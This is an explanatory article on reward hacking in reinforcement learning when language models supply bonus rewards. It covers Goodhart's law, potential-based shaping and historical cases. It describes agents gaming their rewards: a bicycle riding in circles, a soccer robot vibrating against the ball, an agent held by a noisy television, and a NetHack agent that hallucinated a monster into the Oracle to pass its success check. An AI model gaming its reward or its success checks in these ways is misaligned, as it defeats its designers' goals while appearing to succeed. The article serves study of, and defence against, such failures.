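# Reward hacking when a language model supplies the bonus reward in reinforcement learning

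## Background: sparse tasks, bonus rewards and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour that does not serve the designers' goal, and it can happen with any reward that measures that goal imperfectly. In recent years, researchers have used language models to supply part of the reward, usually as a bonus on tasks whose own reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from. The bonus can help a great deal, but the agent may find a way to increase it without doing the task.

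### Policy, episode and return

At each time step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Training aims to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, write the return from step t as

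Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 100 steps ahead is worth about 0.37 now, and one that lies 640 steps ahead is worth less than 0.002.

Many algorithms improve the policy by following a gradient:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ|Sₜ) · Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

Here J is the expected return, π(Aₜ|Sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action Aₜ in state Sₜ, and Q is the expected return after that action. The first factor is the direction in which to move the network's weights to make the action more likely, and Q scales the step. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm of this family, also limits how far a single update can move the policy. If every return is zero, every update is zero as well.

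### A key, a door and a goal

DoorKey, a puzzle from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, has sparse rewards. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a green square. Farama's official documentation, *Door Key*, gives the reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) for reaching the square and 0 for failure. With a limit of 640 steps, an agent receives 0.91 if it arrives at step 64 and 0.1 if it arrives at the last step. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) point out in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* that the agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door.

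This reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere and positive only on a rare event. Until an agent first reaches the green square, it receives the same reward for holding the key as for bumping into a wall, so it cannot learn from the reward that holding the key is better. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes such rewards as easy to define and faithful to the task, but hard to optimise because they provide "zero gradients almost everywhere".

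How much a sparse reward hurts learning depends on how often the agent reaches the goal by chance, which depends on the size of the grid. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on the task reward alone for 3,000 episodes, with ten random seeds. The agents succeeded in 99.8% of their last hundred episodes on the 5×5 grid, but only 2.3% on the 8×8 grid. The rules and the reward formula are the same in both, so random wandering probably finds the goal often enough to get learning started on the small grid but hardly ever finds it on the larger one.

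### Adding a bonus

The usual remedy is to pay the agent for something that happens more often:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

Papers often call the task reward "extrinsic" and the bonus "intrinsic". The weight β sets how much a unit of bonus counts relative to a unit of task reward. The learning algorithm receives only the weighted sum, so it cannot treat the task reward as the goal and the bonus as guidance.

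Whether an agent earns more by solving the task or by collecting bonuses can depend on β. Suppose a language model gives a bonus of 1 for every step it approves of in DoorKey, with 640 steps and γ = 0.99, and it approves of every step. An agent that walks to the goal in 30 steps collects a discounted 0.72 from the task reward and 26β from the bonus. An agent that wanders until time runs out collects no task reward and almost 100β from the bonus. At β = 0.001, going to the goal earns more (0.74 versus 0.10), but at β = 0.02, wandering does (2.00 versus 1.24). The two earn the same when β is just below 0.01.

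Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the bonus weight using random network distillation, which involves no language model and rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. On the 5×5 grid, which PPO solves without a bonus, success was 100% at a weight of 0.01, 14.8% at 0.1 and 4.5% at 0.5. On the 8×8 grid, none of these weights raised success above 1%. It is unclear from success rates alone whether the agents with a heavily weighted bonus sought novelty instead of the goal, or whether the bonus only made the task reward harder to learn from.

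Potential-based shaping is the standard form of bonus that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most bonuses from language models do not have that form. Yang and colleagues explain the general trade-off: each added reward term gives the policy something new to exploit, and sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they offer fewer degrees of freedom.

### Where a language model comes in

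A bonus is easy to write by hand for DoorKey, but not for a large game or a robotics task. A language model is attractive for these harder cases because it already contains something like the common-sense knowledge that keys open doors. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, distinguish four ways of turning that knowledge into a reward.

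In preference-based methods, the language model compares short descriptions of two moments of play and picks the one that shows more progress, or neither. A separate, much smaller network then learns to give each moment a score r that reproduces those choices. The scores are usually linked to the choices by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring moment a to moment b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), so a moment that scores 1 higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The small network supplies the bonus while the agent trains. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) collected all its comparisons before training the agent, and in some runs it set the weight of the task reward to zero, so the agent learned from the bonus alone. On a grid with a key, a door and a goal, a reward model of this type identified taking the key and opening the door as important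 steps, which is information the task reward doesn't provide.

A similarity reward compares the agent's behavior with a goal sentence written by the designer, and needs no answers from a model. An encoder network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a matching encoder does the same for an image or description of what the agent is doing. The bonus is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao et al., 2024) describes a stricter variant built on the vision-language model CLIP. This variant divides probability among the goal sentence and a set of alternative sentences, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if the goal's share passes a threshold. Both versions measure how closely the agent's behavior resembles a description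 of the goal, which is not quite the same as achieving it.

The most direct way to get a reward from a language model is to ask it to judge what the agent has done. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's objective and a text version of the agent's behaviour, and asked whether the behaviour met the objective. A small program then turned the reply into a 1 or a 0. Quadros and colleagues instead prompted a model after every action, listing the objects in view and the mission, and the model rated from 0 to 10 how much the new state helped. They stored every answer so that they didn't have to query the model again when a prompt was repeated. The main practical obstacle to prompting at every step is the number of queries, since, as Zheng and colleagues note, many applications involve millions or billions of observations.

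Lastly, the language model can write the reward as a program. It reads a description of the environment and produces a function that takes the state and the action and returns a number. The function then runs without the model, using little compute, and a person can read it to see what it rewards. In the interface that Wang and colleagues used, the function also has a memory that lasts for the episode, so it can give the reward for the key once and not on every step that the agent carries it. Some systems repeat the process. Eureka, which Cao and colleagues summarise, samples several candidate functions, trains agents on each, keeps the best and has the model improve it.

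Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained agents on each of the four reward sources, with no task reward, in web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated robot manipulation. Preferences were the only source that worked in all of them. Direct scores came close on the short web tasks, similarity did worst overall, and the results for code depended heavily on whether a program could read the environment's state. These results rank the sources by usefulness, not by resistance to exploitation, because a poor average can come from an agent that found a loophole or from one that learned nothing in particular.

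All four can produce a false positive reward, which is a reward given when the agent has not done what the reward was meant to recognise. Occasional false positives may be harmless, but they become a problem when the agent can produce them at will.

### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

A proxy is a quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing they want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) trace the law to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. They also give what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking, the corresponding idea in reinforcement learning.

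Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, a pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair is not hackable when the robot must either clean a room or leave it, because no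 change in which rooms it cleans raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Such safe simplifications generally depend on restricting the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes all policies, even those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two weightings rank policies differently, and neither gives every policy the same return, some small change in those frequencies will raise one return and lower the other.

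A bonus from a language model is almost certainly hackable in this sense, since nobody expects it to rank all policies exactly as the task reward does. This settles very little in practice, because the definition only requires that some change of policy would raise the bonus and lower the task reward, and training may never make that change. The same paper stresses that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and it calls its own definition arguably too strict.

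Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by its outcome. They start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation, and require that the proxy correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then yields a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as J(proxy-optimal policy) < J(reference policy), where J is measured by the true reward.

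This definition is closer to what people usually mean by the term, but it is hard to apply to sparse tasks. If the task reward stands in for the true reward and the reference policy is an untrained agent on the 8×8 DoorKey grid, the reference earns practically nothing. An agent that only collects the bonus therefore cannot do noticeably worse. An agent trained for the same time without the bonus would be a fairer reference, but even it reaches the goal in only about one episode in forty.

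### Three quantities and three outcomes

The formal definitions compare two reward functions, but a task with a language-model bonus involves the bonus, the task reward and the designers' intended goal. The bonus may not track the task reward, and the task reward may not track the intended goal because the environment's check for success is only a proxy for that goal.

Suppose a household robot is meant to clean a house. Its task reward is 1 at the end of the day if a ceiling camera finds no dirt on the floor, and its bonus comes from a language model that reads the robot's activity log every minute. In bonus exploitation, the robot would brush one clean tile all day, because the log would look like a record of cleaning even though the rest of the floor stayed dirty. In task-reward exploitation, it would sweep the dirt under the rug, where the camera can't see it. Noise could also slow learning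 without any exploitation. The language model would give high scores to unrelated log entries that no routine can reliably produce, and the robot would take far longer to learn to clean.

All three have real counterparts, though some are better documented than others. Wang and colleagues report a case of bonus exploitation in which an agent walked in circles to collect a bonus for forward steps. In the Motif experiments, Klissarov and colleagues found that combining a well-behaved bonus with a task reward could produce an agent that did not serve the task's purpose, and they named this "misalignment by composition". Cases where a bonus lowered success and nobody established why are common, and noise is often the most natural guess for them.

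Training curves are only partly useful for detecting exploitation. Task-reward exploitation looks like success on every curve, so someone has to watch what the agent does. In bonus exploitation, the bonus rises while the task reward stays flat or falls, but a healthy run on a sparse task can look the same for a long time. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but has not yet found the green square, also has a rising bonus and a task reward of zero.

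## Earlier cases without language models, and the theory of safe bonuses

Agents exploited bonus rewards before language models supplied them. In two cases, a simulated bicycle in 1998 and a maze with a television in 2018, the bonus was a short formula, so it is fairly easy to work out what it rewarded. Failures like the bicycle's led to a theorem about which bonuses are safe to add to any task. Most bonuses from language models don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the known fixes for them tend to work worst on long tasks with sparse rewards, where a bonus is most needed.

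### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they paid the agent for getting closer to the goal and charged it nothing for moving away again. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes the pair's own diagnosis, which is that their reward function really did reward this behaviour. (The circles have shrunk in the retelling: *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, an online list of such stories, calls them tiny.)

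Some arithmetic makes the incentive clearer. Suppose the bonus is 1 for every metre by which the bicycle gets closer to a distant goal. A lap of radius r is 2πr metres long. On one half of it the bicycle gets 2r metres closer, and on the other half it loses those metres at no charge. Circling therefore earns 1/π, or about 0.32, per metre ridden, while riding straight at the goal earns 1. Circling is the slower way to earn, but it never has to stop. If the goal is D metres away, the straight ride earns D and ends, and a circling agent passes that total once it has ridden πD metres. (This leaves out discounting and any reward for arriving.)

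The same online list describes a soccer robot that David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. In both cases the designers rewarded something that normally comes before success, and the agent could repeat it without ever succeeding. Nearly thirty years after the bicycle, the MiniGrid agent of Wang and colleagues did much the same thing when it walked in circles to collect a bonus for forward steps.

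These are clear cases of bonus exploitation because anyone can see the circles in a plot of the bicycle's path and work out from the reward function why circling earns reward.

### The television in the maze

Curiosity is a bonus that pays the agent for being surprised. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, computed it as

bonus = ‖ f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

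where xₜ is what the agent sees at step t and aₜ is its action. The network φ reduces an image to a list of numbers called features, and f is a second network that tries to predict the features of the next image. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction. As f improves, familiar places stop paying, and the agent has to go somewhere new.

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on this bonus alone, without the game's reward, in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. With one choice of features, the agent collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, hitting bricks produces wall patterns that are hard to predict, while losing all lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The bonus therefore favours keeping the ball in play. The researchers suggest that novelty and score often go together because designers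 build games to lead players to new things. In a few games, such as Atlantis and IceHockey, novelty and score did not go together or the agent explored poorly, and it could do worse than random play.

A prediction-error bonus causes trouble when part of the environment is random. Even a perfect model can't predict a coin toss, so its error never falls to zero. If surprise is measured as −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened, the average bonus under a perfect model equals the entropy of the transition. The agent gets a bonus of ln 8, or about 2.08, each time a television switches to one of eight equally likely images, but no bonus in a corridor the model has learned. With squared error, the television's bonus settles at the variance of the features, which is also above zero.

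The team had not seen this happen in the games, so they built an environment to produce it. The agent started in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, in the room farthest from the goal, and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. PPO with the task reward alone never found the goal in any trial. With the curiosity bonus added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

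The published experiment compares the task reward agents earned with and without the television, so it doesn't directly show that an agent couldn't stop watching, as people often tell the story. Slower learning with the television could mean that the agent stood in front of the screen changing channels, or that it wandered about because the bonus was too noisy to guide it. Some agents recovered, so at least those agents were not stuck at the television permanently.

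Random images that the agent could not influence would only be noise, but the extra action lets the agent produce them by pressing a button and so reliably earn the bonus. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) accordingly calls the television-watching policy reward hacking. One of the feature types in the maze experiment came from a network that learned to infer the agent's action from two successive images. This should filter out changes that the agent did not cause, but it does not filter out channel changes that the agent triggers. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this approach as vulnerable to a television with a remote control.

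The problem and its first proposed solution both go back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. He proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error over time instead of the error itself, so that an agent would stop earning a bonus for watching a noisy television, which it cannot get better at predicting. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a new bonus of this kind and still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. A bonus may also prevent the problem with only some televisions. *BAMDP Shaping* points out that an agent that ignores a screen flipping between a few preset images could stay forever in front of one that shows an endless series of new ones.

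### A bonus that cancels around every loop

The bicycle's designers could have charged the agent for retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how large such a charge must be. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, pay the bonus

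F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over the first T steps of an episode, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. The sum therefore collapses to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which also removes the first term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't change it.

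Klassen's slides illustrate the point with an undiscounted task in which a row of four positions leads to a goal. Every move along the row has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. The naive bonus adds 3 for every forward move along the row. The potential-based version gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9.

| | Task reward only | Bonus of 3 for moving forward | Potential-based bonus |
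|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One lap, forward and back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from the first position to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the naive bonus, each lap adds 1 to the total, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough gets a higher total than one that reaches the goal. With the potential-based bonus, each lap lowers the total by 2, as it does in the task itself. Both bonuses give the same reward for going forward, but only the potential-based one subtracts reward for going back.

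Discounting makes the cancellation harder to see. For example, if state A has potential 2, state B has potential 5, and γ is 0.9, moving from A to B gives a bonus of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and moving back gives 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2. One lap from A totals 2.5 − 0.9 × 3.2 = −0.38, but looping is no worse than standing still in A, which gives −0.2 per step. Looping forever totals −0.38/(1 − 0.81) = −2, and standing still forever totals −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2. Both totals are −Φ(A), which matches the formula. If the agent received the 2.5 but not the −3.2, looping forever would total about 13.2.

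The same argument works from the middle of an episode. Whatever the agent does from state s onwards, the bonus changes its expected return by −Φ(s). If Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a, then with the bonus it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in the state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The identity holds for any policy, not only the optimal one, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is also nearly optimal without it.

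Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that the potential-based form is the only additive bonus sure to leave the optimal policy unchanged when the designer knows nothing about how actions change the state or what the task rewards. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) later showed that this remains true even if the guarantee only has to cover a much smaller set of possible dynamics. A bonus of another form may still be harmless on a particular task, but the designer has to know something about the task to be sure.

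### What a potential can teach

Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of the optimal return from each state as the potential. In a grid where every step gives a reward of -1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag collected. A good potential for DoorKey would be similar, with the key and the open door in place of the flags.

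A bad potential can't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy slower to find. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several algorithms that learn Q-values, adding the bonus has the same effect on every update as starting from Q-values set by the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at the Q-values, which saves time if it is good but has to be unlearned if it is wrong.

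A potential-based bonus does not change the exact advantage that PPO uses to update the policy. The advantage is Q(s, a) minus the average return from s, and the bonus lowers both by Φ(s). For example, if an agent on the 8×8 DoorKey grid never reaches the green square, its exact advantage for picking up the key is zero with or without any potential-based bonus, because by the end of the episode the agent loses whatever bonus it gained for the key. Potential-based bonuses can still help PPO in practice, because PPO works from estimates of future return that take time to learn. Until those estimates account for the later loss, picking up the key appears to increase the return. The benefit therefore depends on errors in the estimates and fades as they improve.

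### Where the guarantee ends

The theorem requires the right potential at the end of an episode. Suppose the potential in DoorKey is 0 at the start, 1 when the agent holds the key, 2 once the door is open and 0 at the goal, with no discounting. An agent that reaches the goal at step 64 of 640 gets 0.91 from the task, and its bonuses add up to zero. Another agent opens the door and then wanders until time runs out. If the program sets the potential to zero at the time limit, this agent's bonuses also add up to zero, so it earns nothing. If the program ends the episode without resetting the potential, the agent keeps a total bonus of 2, so wandering after opening the door earns more than reaching the goal.

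Discounting can hide this mistake. At γ = 0.99, the leftover 2 is worth about 0.003 at the start of a 640-step episode, compared with 0.48 for the goal. The error therefore matters mainly when episodes are short or discounting is weak. In Klassen's row of positions, the goal has a potential of 9, but this causes no problem because every completed episode ends at that goal and receives the same 9.

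The original theorem also requires a potential that depends on the state alone. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), other researchers later extended the method to potentials that depend on both the state and the action, and to potentials that change over time. Potentials that change over time are useful if a reward model keeps learning while the agent trains.

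Language-model bonuses usually break the conditions in a more basic way. A similarity score or a rating from 0 to 10 may depend on the current state alone, but the agent normally receives the whole score at every step instead of the change in it. If a model gives 8 for standing in front of the door, the agent earns 8 for every step it stays there. Using the rating as a potential would fix this. With γ = 0.99 and a rating of 0 elsewhere, the agent would get 7.92 for arriving, lose 0.08 for each step it stayed, and lose 8 for leaving.

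Other bonuses depend on what happened earlier in the episode. In Motif, the system that learns from a language model's preferences, the bonus for a game message shrinks as the message recurs within an episode. This reduces the reward for repetition by an amount that depends on the formula. If a message worth 1 appears 640 times, the agent collects a total of 640 when the bonus doesn't shrink, about 49 when it is divided by the square root of the count, 7.0 when divided by the count, and 1.6 when divided by the square of the count. Dividing by the square keeps the total below 1.65 however often the message recurs, while the other two divisors let it grow slowly without limit.

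A one-off bonus, such as 1 for first picking up the key, stops loops completely. It is also similar to a potential-based bonus. If the potential is 1 once the agent has held the key and 0 before then, the potential-based bonus without discounting adds 1 at the first pickup and subtracts 1 at the end of the episode. The usual one-off bonus leaves out only the subtraction. This does little harm in DoorKey, because the agent needs the key anyway. In a large game, however, a language model might give bonuses for hundreds of events that have nothing to do with the task, and the agent could spend the whole episode collecting them.

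A safe bonus can depend on the past. In the grid with the flags, Ng and colleagues made the list of collected flags part of the state. *BAMDP Shaping* extends this to everything the agent has experienced, so a potential can depend on what the agent has learned. Its curiosity example uses the prediction error as the potential. The agent gets a bonus when it turns towards the television, because the error rises, and loses that bonus when it looks away.

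### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theorem to potentials that depend on any variables, provided the task has episodes and the potential meets a condition at the end of each one. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains the condition and the method that follows from it. The agent receives its bonuses as usual, and the method subtracts their accumulated total at the last step of the episode. The total bonus is then the same for every policy, so the set of optimal policies can't change. This covers counts, one-off bonuses and learned reward models. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) treats such history-dependent rewards at greater length.

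The one remaining restriction is that a bonus must not depend on the agent's later actions. A language model that reads a finished episode and then assigns bonuses to its early steps would break this rule.

The penalty needed to cancel earlier bonuses can become very large. At γ = 0.99, a reward 639 steps in the future is discounted to about 1/615 of its value, so cancelling a bonus of 1 received at the first step of a 640-step episode takes a penalty of about 615 at the last step. If the agent received a bonus of 1 at every step before the last, the final penalty would be around 61,000. A normalised version keeps the penalty smaller by first subtracting an estimate of the average bonus under the current policy. Even so, the agent has to learn to predict a large penalty at the end of a long episode, and until it does, it can still pursue the bonus. The 2025 paper describes earlier methods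 of this family as a poor fit for long episodes that need a lot of exploration, and offers a form in which the total bonus may depend on the agent's actions without changing the optimal policy.

All these guarantees concern the optimal policy, so a real training run may still get stuck pursuing the bonus before reaching it.

### Putting the task reward first

Another approach leaves the bonus as it is and restricts what the agent may give up for it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, noticed that curiosity bonuses help on Atari games that are hard to explore but often hurt on easy ones, where the agent keeps exploring after it has found plenty of task reward. They state the problem as

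maximise J_task(π) + J_bonus(π), subject to J_task(π) = max J_task,

where J_task and J_bonus are the expected returns from the task reward and the bonus. The bonus may then only decide between policies that are equally good at the task.

Nobody knows the maximum in advance, so the algorithm also trains a policy on the task reward alone and uses its performance as the standard. When the policy with the bonus falls below that standard, the algorithm gives the task reward more weight, and otherwise it gives the bonus more weight. This adjustment replaces the fixed weight β, which a designer would otherwise have to guess for each task. Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

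The better the comparison policy, the stricter the constraint. In the television maze, PPO without a bonus never reached the goal, so an agent that only changed channels would match PPO's task reward of zero and satisfy the constraint in practice. On such tasks the method has to let the bonus dominate, because the agent can find the goal only by exploring, and it has no way to separate useful exploration from exploitation of the bonus until an agent has earned some task reward. Once an agent reaches the goal regularly, the constraint starts to protect against that exploitation.

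### Why a proxy can help first and hurt later

An agent that exploits a bonus has often improved at the task first. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat sides, and any reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. A policy's return is how far it lies in that direction. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the solid, then along that side.

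Training with a bonus can raise the task reward at first and then lower it, as an example with two variables shows. Let x be the task reward that an agent collects per episode and y the bonus, so that training increases x + y. Suppose a unit of task reward takes three times as long to earn as a unit of bonus, so that the time limit is 3x + y ≤ 4, and suppose the bonus can't exceed 2.5. From (0, 0), the sum rises fastest when both rewards grow equally, so the agent moves to (1, 1), where it has no time left. After that, it can increase the sum only by giving up 1 unit of task reward for every 3 units of bonus. It ends at (0.5, 2.5), where the total has risen from 2 to 3 and the task reward has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

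The outcome changes if the bonus is slower to earn than the task reward, so that x + 3y ≤ 4. The agent again moves diagonally to (1, 1), but then it gives up bonus to gain task reward and ends at (4, 0). Both examples have the same task reward, the same bonus and the same 45-degree angle between the directions of the task reward and the proxy. Only the environment's limits differ, so the proxy's quality alone isn't enough to predict whether the task reward will fall.

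Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop training. Suppose a designer knows only that the true reward lies within 45 degrees of the proxy. Moving along the diagonal is safe because every such reward rises or stays level. At (1, 1) the agent turns and starts to move at about 63 degrees to the proxy. It could now be moving at up to 108 degrees to the true reward, and any angle above 90 degrees would reduce that reward, so the rule is to stop training. In the first example, this prevents a loss of half a unit of task reward. In the second, the agent makes the same turn, so the rule stops it at a task reward of 1 when it could have reached 4. The rule can therefore sacrifice a lot of task reward for safety. It also requires a trustworthy bound on the angle, which is hard to get for a bonus from a language model.

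The picture assumes that both rewards influence training from the start. On a sparse task, the agent receives only the bonus until it first reaches the goal. In the two-dimensional example, it would move straight up the y axis from (0, 0) towards (0, 2.5), and its task reward would stay at zero. When researchers over-optimise language models against a learned reward, they often see the true score rise and then fall, and the fall is a useful warning. An agent on a sparse task may exploit the bonus from the beginning, in which case there is no fall to warn them.

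## NetHack: the agent that hallucinated the Oracle

An agent on a sparse task can also exploit the task reward instead of the bonus. The clearest example comes from Motif, the system that learns a bonus from a language model's preferences. Its agent had to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon of the game NetHack. Instead, the agent stayed on the first level, ate a hallucinogenic corpse and stood next to a monster until the monster looked like the Oracle. This passed the task's success check, so the agent received the reward.

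### From game messages to a bonus

NetHack is a 1987 game that displays its dungeon as a grid of text symbols. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it to the surface. Every game has a new dungeon, and a player who dies starts over. The NetHack Learning Environment, a benchmark from 2020, lets agents play the game and rewards them for various tasks. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game prints a short message about what just happened, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!". Klissarov and colleagues built the whole bonus from these messages.

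They began with about ten million screens from agents at different stages of training to maximise the game's score, so the screens covered both weak and stronger play. They drew 500,000 pairs of screens and gave Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, only the messages from each pair, not the map or the agent's actions. The team prompted the model to give background on NetHack, analyse both messages, and then name the better one or neither. They also instructed it to prefer play that raises the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

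Llama often made sensible choices even when its reasoning was wrong. In one comparison, the first message mentioned a staircase up and an orcish helm, and the second was "It's solid stone." Llama chose the first, partly on the grounds that the staircase suggested a way deeper into the dungeon, although it led up.

A small network then learned a score r for each message. Let P(a ≻ b) be the probability of preferring message a to message b, which follows from their scores through the Bradley–Terry model. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

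L = −E[ 1(y = a) ln P(a ≻ b) + 1(y = b) ln P(b ≻ a) + 1(y = neither) ln √(P(a ≻ b) · P(b ≻ a)) ]

where y is Llama's answer, E is the average over all pairs, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose Llama preferred a. If the network gives that preference a probability of 0.9, the loss for the pair is 0.11, and if the network gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.30. If Llama answered "neither", the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when both messages have the same score, so these answers pull the two scores together.

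The agent does not receive r directly. Klissarov and colleagues first rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The bonus for a message m is then

bonus(m) = r(m) / N(m)ᵏ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. They set ε to the median score, so the lower half of messages earns nothing, and they set k to 3. The second appearance of a message therefore earns an eighth of what the first did, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. However often a message recurs, its total stays below 1.21 times its first payment.

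The threshold and the count limit the damage from bad scores. One of the highest-scoring messages was "It's a wall.", and Llama had a general bias towards longer messages. An agent that walks into a wall for the first time may get a false positive reward, but it can't collect much more by doing it again. The closest thing to bonus exploitation in the Motif experiments happened when the team removed the count. The agent fell into endless loops because the bonus encouraged it to use armour and weapons that its set of actions did not let it use.

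The agent learned with PPO from a weighted sum of the bonus and the task reward. The example run in the code that Klissarov and colleagues released lasts 2 billion steps. They estimate that Llama 2 70B needs about 72 GPU-hours to compare 100,000 pairs. At that rate, all 500,000 pairs would take about 360 GPU-hours.

### What the agent learned from the bonus alone

An agent trained only on the bonus achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. An agent trained on both scored higher still.

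The two agents also played differently. The score-trained agent hurried down the dungeon, where it met monsters too strong for it. The bonus-trained agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which is closer to how people play. Every character starts with a pet, such as a kitten or a little dog, and the score-trained agent killed it in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earns points, and a living pet kills monsters that the agent could have killed for points. The bonus-trained agent killed its pet in 33.4% of games, with a spread of 25 percentage points either way.

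The bonus also helped on tasks with sparse rewards. Two of these reward the agent only when it reaches the third or the fourth dungeon level. Agents trained with the task reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with a novelty bonus from random network distillation. Motif's agents made significant progress even without the task reward, because Llama tended to prefer messages that suggest exploration, such as ones about opening doors and finding hidden passages.

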